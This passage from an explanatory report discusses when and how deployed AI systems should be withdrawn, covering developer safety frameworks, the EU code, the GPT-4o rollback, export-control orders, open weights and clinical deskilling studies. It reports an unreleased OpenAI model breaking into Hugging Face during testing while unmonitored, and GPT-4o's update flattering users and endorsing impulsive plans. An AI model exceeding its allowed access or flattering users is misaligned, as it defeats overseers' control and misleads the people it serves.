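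OpenAI previously said it wouldn't release a model with more than a "medium risk", according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI's 2025 framework drops the low and medium levels and allows the release of High-capability models with sufficient safeguards. The change is smaller than it sounds because the old limit applied to risk after mitigation. One critic, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found the new structure more sensible but thought it "isn't much of a commitment" because it generally doesn't state how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work.

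In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would rewrite the framework again, after one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. OpenAI had also found that its forthcoming Astra model might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the escaped model because it had underestimated what the model could do. New monitoring is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and adds about 20% to the computing cost.

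These changes mostly strengthen controls before release. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should not continue any frontier reinforcement learning run without structured safety documentation. A similar requirement for released models would make developers show periodically why each one should stay in use.

### Google's conditions for accepting risk

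Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 2026) applies its risk management process before and after deployment. When a model reaches an alert threshold for a dangerous capability, Google assesses how close the model is to that capability and prepares a response plan. Most plans focus on protecting the model's parameters from theft and on deployment measures such as safety training and monitoring.

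Before Google externally deploys a model that could be misused, it must judge that the remaining risk is acceptable. If later evidence showed that the risk was no longer acceptable, Google would lose its stated justification for offering the model. But deciding what is acceptable is largely a matter of judgement, since Google considers the scope of the deployment, how well the mitigations work and the history of related incidents.

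Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework adds a lower set of capability levels that trigger risk assessment earlier, and raises the security standard for misuse risks. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes both changes but criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with little external accountability.

### How rival models affect the decision

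Google, OpenAI and Anthropic can all take other developers' models into account when deciding how much risk to accept. Google reasons that if other public models are similarly capable and have few mitigations, its own release probably adds little risk. OpenAI may adjust its required safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, as long as this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must both approve any decision that relies heavily on such comparisons.

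Comparing a model with the alternative is reasonable for a single decision, but it can keep several dangerous models in use. If two companies offer equally dangerous models, each can argue that withdrawing its own would achieve little while the other stays available, even though the public would be safer if both withdrew. This is another reason to apply the absolute limit discussed earlier as well as any comparison. An outside body may have to set that limit, because neither company would improve safety much by acting alone.

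*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) recommends setting thresholds to prevent unacceptable risks. It cites NIST's advice that when severe harm is occurring or catastrophic risks are present, organisations should safely stop development and deployment until they can manage the risks. The advice makes no exception for risks that a competitor also creates.

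### The EU code names withdrawal

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025), which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed, is more explicit than the companies' frameworks. Its safety and security chapter covers the most capable models. Signatories may proceed with a model only if they determine that its systemic risks (large-scale risks to the public or the economy) are acceptable.

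If the risks are unacceptable or may soon become so, the signatory must hold the model back, restrict it, withdraw it from the market or recall it, as necessary. It must also add mitigations and reassess the risks before going ahead. Withdrawing a model from the market here means ending its supply, which is the AI Act's narrower sense of the term.

The code therefore gives signatories a clear duty to respond when a released model becomes too dangerous. But each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so the duty is only as strict as those criteria. Signing the code is voluntary, although the AI Act lets the European Commission require similar steps from developers that haven't signed.

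### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI's best-known reversal was of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans, behavior that researchers call sycophancy. This was not among the dangers tracked in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI described what went wrong in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

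The update had done well in OpenAI's standard automated tests. In A/B tests, which compare versions by giving them to different groups of users, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy. It chose to rely on the favourable test results rather than the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

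| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 24–25 April | Released the update to ChatGPT users |
| 27 April | Concluded from user feedback and internal signals that the behaviour was unacceptable, and changed the model's standing instructions that night |
| 28 April | Began restoring the previous version |
| 29 April | Completed the rollback, after about 24 hours |

The episode lasted about five days. OpenAI could act quickly because it had a working earlier version to return to and could change the standing instructions while it prepared the full rollback. Most of the delay came from recognising the problem.

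OpenAI thinks the update went wrong partly because training gave weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened another training signal that had limited flattery. The A/B tests were poorly suited to detecting this, because people who enjoy flattery may prefer a flattering model.

An organisation could also overlook a fault like this in its own records. Suppose the invented office's AI began to agree with whatever view the staff expressed first. Staff would no longer override it and might rate it highly. But an audit would show that joint accuracy had fallen from 91.6% to the unassisted baseline of 89.0%, and that the loss had risen from 192 to 290.

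After the rollback, OpenAI said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results were good. This stricter rule is useful because testers often notice a new kind of fault before anyone has built a test for it.

### The order to withdraw Anthropic's models

A government can also remove a model that its developer wants to keep available. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned 19 days later, on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) treats the intervention as part of a de facto licensing system.

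Export controls restrict who may receive a technology, usually for reasons of national security or foreign policy. A hospital or welfare office can therefore lose access to a model that performs well there, and it can't prevent this by showing that its results are good.

If the invented office handled its 1,000 cases over a year and relied on one of these models, it would have decided about 52 cases without the AI. At its usual rates, this would have led to less than half an extra miss on average, or more than 400 across 1,000 such offices. An office whose staff had lost their skill would have missed more, and one that had let the AI decide alone might have had nobody ready to take over.

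The order also shows that comparing only one customer's losses has limits. A security risk may be serious enough to justify these extra misses, but neither the office nor the developer can determine that from accuracy records. The government would have to weigh the risk it expected to prevent against the harm to people whose decisions depended on the models.

### Why open weights can't be withdrawn

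OpenAI could replace GPT-4o because it controlled the servers that ran ChatGPT. Some developers instead publish a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it responds. Anyone with enough computing power can then run a copy, and the developer cannot switch it off.

After releasing an open-weight model, a developer can stop offering it, warn users and publish a safer version. It can also ask hosting sites to remove the files, but people who have already downloaded the model keep their copies and can retrain them to remove the safeguards. Because a recall can't reliably reduce the risk to an acceptable level, the developer largely has to decide before release whether the risk is acceptable.

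The company frameworks partly reflect the difficulty of recalling a model once its weights are public. OpenAI treats publishing an existing model's weights as a significant change that can require a new assessment, and its tests should account for users retraining the model. Google can accept weaker security for a model's weights if it judges that the benefits of releasing them openly outweigh the risks. Stolen weights are just as hard to recall, which is one reason all three companies' frameworks cover security against theft.

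An open release can also weaken the case for withdrawing other models. If a company judges how much risk its model adds to that of publicly available models, one dangerous open model may make the added risk look smaller for years.

For an organisation that depends on a model, the same permanence is an advantage. The office could keep the exact version it had tested, and a supplier's business decision couldn't interrupt its work. But it would have to find faults and install fixes itself, since the developer couldn't do so remotely.

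### Staged release, version pinning and notice

In a staged release, developers give a model to a small group before making it widely available, while they can still limit the harm from a fault. For example, Google initially withheld Gemini 4 Argon from the public in September 2026, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

Like a trial, a small first stage can easily miss a rare harm. If 30,000 uses produce no cases, the true rate could still be one in 10,000, which would mean 100,000 cases in a billion uses. A staged release can also miss a harm that the developer isn't looking for. GPT-4o's A/B tests were a kind of staged release, but they didn't expose the flattery because they measured whether users liked the model.

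Version pinning lets an organisation stay on a fixed, dated version of a model instead of automatically receiving the newest one. The flattering update went to ChatGPT, so an organisation using an older dated version through OpenAI's programming interface would have kept the model it had tested. Pinning keeps an earlier measurement of joint accuracy valid for longer, but it doesn't prevent other causes of drift, and the supplier may still change the safeguards or standing instructions around a pinned model.

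Pinning a model version delays improvements as well as faults, and suppliers eventually retire old versions. Notice gives customers time to test a replacement. Anthropic has promised in its developer documentation to give at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. The invented office, with 1,000 cases a year, would receive about 164 new cases in those 60 days. Even if the office audited all of them, its estimate of joint accuracy with the replacement would have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, which is larger than the 2.6-point gain the AI originally brought.

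The office could learn more by immediately testing the replacement on old cases, first without staff and then with staff who hadn't seen those cases. A planned retirement allows time for at least some of this testing, but a safety withdrawal or a government order may allow none. A contract that promises 60 days' notice should therefore also state when the supplier can stop the model immediately and how it will tell its customers.

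## Weighing withdrawal against the alternatives

An organisation whose AI has got worse can carry on, restrict the AI to some cases, suspend it during a repair, or withdraw it. Every option except carrying on sends some or all cases to the fallback, so the choice depends on how well the fallback works now.

### Comparing the options

Suppose that after a period of drift, the invented office's staff and AI together catch only 75 of the 100 positive cases and raise 100 false alarms. Their loss is 25 × 10 + 100 = 350 per 1,000 cases. Before the AI arrived, the staff alone had a loss of 290. If the staff alone would do as well today, the office should stop using the AI, because keeping it adds 60 points of loss per 1,000 cases, as much as missing six more positive cases.

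Whether to suspend or withdraw the system depends on the prospects for repair. If the supplier needs six weeks to fix it and the office decides 1,000 cases a year, about 115 cases will arrive during the repair. Staff deciding them without the AI would incur a loss of about 33, compared with 40 if the faulty AI stayed in use. Suspension is therefore worthwhile even for a short repair. It should have an end date, when the office either restores the system or withdraws it. Otherwise the suspension may become permanent without the office having prepared for that.

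Restricting the system can be better than keeping it in full use or withdrawing it if the fault affects only one kind of case. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 cases arrive on a redesigned form that the AI often misreads. With the AI, staff catch 5 of the 20 positive cases on that form and raise 40 false alarms. On the other 800 cases, they catch 70 of the 80 positive cases and raise 60 false alarms. Without the AI, they do equally well on both forms.

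| | Loss on new form | Loss on other cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff use the AI for everything | 190 | 160 | 350 |
| Staff work alone | 58 | 232 | 290 |
| Staff use the AI only for other cases | 58 | 160 | 218 |

The office can do this only if it can tell the two kinds of case apart when they arrive. It should also check the pattern on new cases, because anyone who divides old records in enough ways will find some category where the AI did badly by chance.

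The fallback can be something other than staff working alone. NIST recommends considering semi-automated and non-automated methods, and an office might also return to an earlier version of the model or add a second reviewer.

### What makes a risk unmitigable in practice

When nobody knows the cause of a fault, engineers can still try changes until the errors disappear from their tests, but they can't be sure they have removed the fault rather than hidden it. Amsterdam's engineers nearly eliminated one bias when they tested on old applications, but a different one appeared in the live pilot.

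A repair may also come too late. If it takes six months, running the system in the meantime at a loss of 350 a year instead of 290 adds 30 points, the equivalent of three missed people. An office might tolerate that if a missed applicant can reapply next month, but not if the applicant could die.

Other repairs reduce one kind of error but increase another. If the office set the AI to flag more cases, staff might catch 85 positive cases instead of 75 but raise 220 false alarms instead of 100. The loss would rise from 350 to 370, even though staff would miss fewer cases.

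The most commonly proposed alternative to withdrawal is to add a human check, which fails if the reviewer can't see the error. When pathologists' final diagnoses matched a lung model's wrong answer, the pathologists had usually made a mistake on the same case without the AI too. Before counting a reviewer as a mitigation, an office should seed the reviewed cases with errors of the kind it is worried about. If reviewers catch 3 out of 50, the check provides almost no protection against those errors.

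### When the fallback has got worse too

Now suppose that years of working with the AI have made the staff less skilled. Without it, they would catch 72 positive cases and raise 90 false alarms, for a loss of 370. Withdrawing the AI today would make decisions slightly worse.

That affects when the office should stop using the AI and how it should prepare. Suppose three months of training on old cases would bring the staff back to a loss of 290 per 1,000 cases, and about 250 new cases would arrive in that time. If the office kept the AI until the training ended, its loss on those cases would be 87.5. If it stopped at once and the staff improved only at the end, the loss would be 92.5. The difference of 5 is half the loss from missing one person, so a short delay is reasonable. But if working alone restored the staff's skill steadily from the first day, their loss would average 330 per 1,000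 cases, or 82.5 on the 250 new cases, and the office would do better to stop immediately.

Neither case justifies keeping the AI indefinitely. The loss over another year with it would be 60 points higher than over a year with retrained staff. The AI also compares better as the staff get worse. If their loss rose to 450, an AI-assisted loss of 440 would look like an improvement. An absolute limit on loss, such as the 290 the office once achieved without AI, prevents this. The present system fails that limit however weak the fallback is. A weak fallback is then a reason to prepare the withdrawal carefully, with a deadline.

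Some lost skills stop mattering. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, quotes the surgeon Nabil Chehade, who once worried that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery couldn't open an abdomen if something went wrong. Chehade says that better technology later made open surgery unnecessary for many complications. An organisation can rely on the same argument only if it has another working technology to fall back on, because staff who serve as the fallback still need the skill.

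Retraining may also be harder if some staff never learned to do the work without AI. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* distinguishes deskilling, losing an ability, from "never-skilling", never developing it because AI did the work. If a fifth of the office's staff leave each year, after three years about half of the team will never have decided cases there without AI, and they may need full training instead of a refresher.

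### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence that AI can weaken a fallback comes from colonoscopy, where software can mark suspected growths on the doctor's screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The centres introduced AI in late 2021 in a trial that switched it on or off by date, so the doctors still did some colonoscopies without it.

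The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. The rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

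In the later period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the 734 examinations they did with AI. That was 2.9 points higher than their unassisted rate in the same period, but 3.1 points lower than their unassisted rate before the AI arrived. Chance could explain the second difference. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI if the doctors in the control group also use it at other times. The same concern applies to MASAI, where mostly the same radiologists read mammograms with and without AI.

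The study had no comparison centres that never introduced AI, so other changes could have caused the fall. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so doctors may have been more tired or rushed. Osmani also doubts that people with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues explain that Poland had suspended its national screening programme, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists. That could have changed the mix of patients as well as the workload.

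The fall was also uneven, with the five women among the 19 doctors accounting for about two thirds of it. Their earlier detection rate had been unusually high, at 37.5%, so some of their decline may have been a return to normal. The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) found per examination stayed the same. Replying to letters about the study, the researchers called their work "hypothesis-generating".

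In one of those letters, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend auditing performance with and without AI separately and scheduling regular practice with the AI off. Separate audits are clearly useful, but the practice is less certain to work, because the Polish doctors did nearly half of their later colonoscopies without AI and still found fewer adenomas. If the AI did cause the decline, frequent work without AI was not enough to prevent it.

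### Studies that found no lasting loss

Other studies are more reassuring. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and 27.2% after it was removed. For less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%. Neither change was statistically significant.

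Timing may explain why the Norwegian and Polish results conflict, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days and the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade after the AI is removed, which would make withdrawal easier. But their interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall of about five points, nearly as large as the one in Poland.

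*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) analysed 4,712 colonoscopies over three years at a Japanese centre with AI in half its examination rooms. Detection without AI did not decline. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, welcomes the result but notes that the study covered a single centre and that some of its authors had developed the AI.

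There is less evidence about people who learn with AI from the start. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, studied six Polish doctors and found that those who had trained with AI later performed better without it than the others did, but six doctors are too few to settle the matter. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, which pools five trials, says the priority for future research is to find out how people perform without AI after training with it.

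In a review from October 2026, Sánchez found direct evidence of clinical deskilling only in the Polish study. So an organisation shouldn't assume either that its staff have lost skill or that they have kept it. To find out, it needs current decisions that staff have made without AI.

Withdrawing a system can also mean losing its benefits. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies in the US veterans' health system, which compared 42 randomly selected facilities that received AI with 97 that did not. AI raised adenoma detection regardless of the doctor's skill. A hospital with similar results would need a good reason to withdraw the AI, and training might be a better way to address a possible loss of skill.

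### Fixed triggers or case-by-case judgement

The main argument for setting a withdrawal trigger in advance is that people find it hard to stop a system once they depend on it. Michigan and Australia kept faulty systems for years after the harm was clear. Managers who agree on a limit before launch don't yet have a record to defend.

But a trigger covers only what somebody thought to measure. With the flattering GPT-4o update, for example, the testers' judgement was better than the measurements. A trigger can also go out of date. A rule that switched off the office's AI if its loss rose above 290 would now leave the cases to staff, whose loss is 370.

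Measured loss also varies by chance. If the office's true loss were 250, its measured loss would exceed 290 in about one year in six, even if the office audited every case. A rule that required permanent withdrawal whenever this happened would remove some good systems.

These objections justify limiting what a trigger does, but not leaving everything to judgement. Crossing a limit should suspend or restrict the system by default. Someone who doesn't run the system could grant a written exception, with a reason and an expiry date. In the office, the poor state of the fallback would justify a three-month exception for retraining. Managers should remain free to stop the AI before it reaches a limit, since an unexpected fault may have no trigger.

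### Who should bear the burden of proof

Suppose the office audits all 1,000 cases and measures a loss of 350. Each miss adds 10 points, so the margin of error from chance is about 98 points, and the system's true long-run loss could be 290 or even lower. If critics had to prove that the AI made decisions worse, the office would need to audit about 2,700 cases, nearly three years' work, before a loss of 350 was clearly above 290.

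If the office had to prove that the AI made decisions better, it would fail immediately. This isn't an impossible standard. When the system was working well, with a loss of 192, the margin was about 69 points. The upper limit was therefore 261, comfortably below 290. (These calculations treat the 290 as exact. In practice it would be uncertain too, and both sides would need more cases.)

The burden should normally fall on the organisation, which chose the system and holds the records. An applicant whom the office wrongly turned away sees only one decision and can't calculate an error rate. The case for placing it there is stronger when the harm is severe or irreversible.

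A strict burden of proof works less well when the fallback is also in doubt. With losses of 350 and 370, the office can't prove that either option is better. It should use the one that looks less harmful, but only for a limited period, and spend that time retraining staff and collecting better evidence.

### Harms that a total can hide

A very severe harm can change the decision even if it is too rare to appear in the office's records. Suppose that in one case in 10,000, the AI leads staff to make a catastrophic mistake that they would never make alone, and the office gives it a weight of 1,000. This adds an average of 100 points per 1,000 cases, so even the original system's loss would rise from 192 to 292, slightly worse than the staff alone. But the office would have only about a 10% chance of seeing such a mistake in a given year. As in a trial, a single serious case with a clear link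 to the AI should therefore be enough to suspend the system.

Colonoscopy may be a real example of an average that hides the most serious errors. According to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, many of the extra adenomas that doctors find with AI are very small, and the benefit for advanced ones is smaller or inconsistent. The letter *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* argues that AI reduces the detection of invasive cancer and the most abnormal precancerous growths. If the letter is right, a higher adenoma detection rate could accompany worse care for the patients in most danger. The US veterans' study can't resolve this because, according to AGA's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, it lacked data on polyp size and advanced growths.

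Harm can also fall mainly on one group. In the earlier example, the office's AI-assisted staff missed 4 of the 10 positive cases among people who applied in a second language. If staff alone would miss only 2 of them, the AI makes things worse for this group even though it reduces total misses from 20 to 12. If staff decided this group's cases without the AI, total misses would fall to 10 and the group would no longer be worse off. If the office couldn't separate the cases, a limit for each group would stop it from using gains elsewhere to excuse the harm.

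Some objections to a system don't depend on error rates. The Dutch tax authority used an algorithm that treated dual nationality as a sign of possible childcare benefit fraud. More accurate predictions would not have made that acceptable, because a person's right not to face suspicion because of their nationality can't be traded for fewer mistakes about other people. The same applies to the right to challenge a decision. An organisation should therefore treat such rights as conditions that every option has to meet, and leave them out of the loss calculation.

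A breach of rights doesn't always require withdrawal. If applicants can't challenge a decision because nobody tells them the reasons, the office may be able to fix the procedure and keep the AI. The office must also hold the fallback to the same standard, since staff working without the AI can also discriminate.

### What withdrawal leaves behind

Switching off an AI system doesn't undo its decisions. In *AI Debris*, Frimpong (2026) uses the title phrase for the effects that remain: lost trust, unassigned responsibility, lost skill, contaminated data, leftover routines and unrepaired harm to people. The Dutch childcare scandal is the better documented of the paper's two cases. A parliamentary inquiry found that the tax authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families of fraud. In 2021, when the algorithm was no longer in use, government reports indicated that fewer than half of the recognised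 victims had received compensation.

The other case is a recruitment tool that Amazon abandoned because it was biased against women. Frimpong acknowledges that no public evidence shows whether the tool influenced Amazon's hiring after its removal. Frimpong argues plausibly that such effects occur, but doesn't measure how common or large they are.

The most urgent duty is to reopen decisions that may have harmed someone. An office with limited time should begin where mistakes are most likely. In the example with the redesigned form, staff using the AI left 155 cases on that form unflagged, and 15 of these involved people who needed help. They left 670 other cases unflagged, of which 10 involved people who needed help. Reviewers would find up to one missed person for every 10 files on the new form, but only one for every 67 elsewhere. The review should include people who never appealed. As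 in an audit, reviewers should not see the original decision before judging a case themselves.

Withdrawing a system requires records. Frimpong's 13-step protocol for shutting down an AI calls for a written reason for withdrawal and a frozen copy of the system's outputs and decision logs. *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning*, a course chapter on AI systems that use personal data, recommends recording the system's final performance and listing everything that depends on it. For example, another department might use the office's risk scores without the office knowing.

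The chapter advises deleting personal data once its purpose has ended, which can conflict with the need to reopen cases. If the office deletes a file too soon, an applicant may lose the only evidence that a decision was wrong. The office should keep the data that reviews and appeals require, restrict who can see it, and set a date for deleting it.

Before anything goes wrong, the office should make sure its contract gives it the right to stop using the AI without a penalty, keep the logs, and run old cases through the withdrawn version. Without that version, the office may be unable to work out which past decisions a fault affected.

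The AI's mistakes can also persist in staff habits and in data. Staff who learned that the AI gives a certain type of applicant a low score may keep skimming those applicants' files. If the office trains its next model on decisions made with the old one, the new model may learn the same errors. An audit of both the files and the new routine can reveal these problems.

Under Frimpong's protocol, a named person is also responsible for the remaining harm. The paper acknowledges that organisations have a strong incentive to refuse, since a candid record of a failure could be used against them in court. It proposes that regulators and large buyers require the protocol, and that the law protect people who report failures in good faith, as in aviation. Nobody has yet tested the protocol, and 13 steps may be too many for a small office. A sensible minimum would be to save the logs, reopen the riskiest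 decisions and name someone to do both.

### Conditions for returning to use

An organisation should decide what would justify bringing the AI back before it is under pressure to do so. For the invented office, reasonable criteria would be:

- Engineers have found the cause, or have shown that the repair works on both the cases that failed and new ones.
- Staff using the repaired AI have a loss clearly below 290, and no group does worse than it would with staff alone.
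- Reviewers have reopened the past decisions most likely to be wrong.
- Staff can take over again at short notice, and a recent test without the AI confirms it.
- A named person has approved the return and set new limits for stopping the system.

The office should compare the repaired system's loss with 290, even if the staff now do worse. If that loss were 192 again, the office would need about 500 audited cases to show that it was below 290. If it were 250, the office would need about 4,000.

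The office can collect some of this evidence by having staff decide old cases they haven't seen. It can then reintroduce the AI for a random share of new cases while staff decide the rest alone. Since the fallback is already running, the office has a control group it would otherwise have to create.
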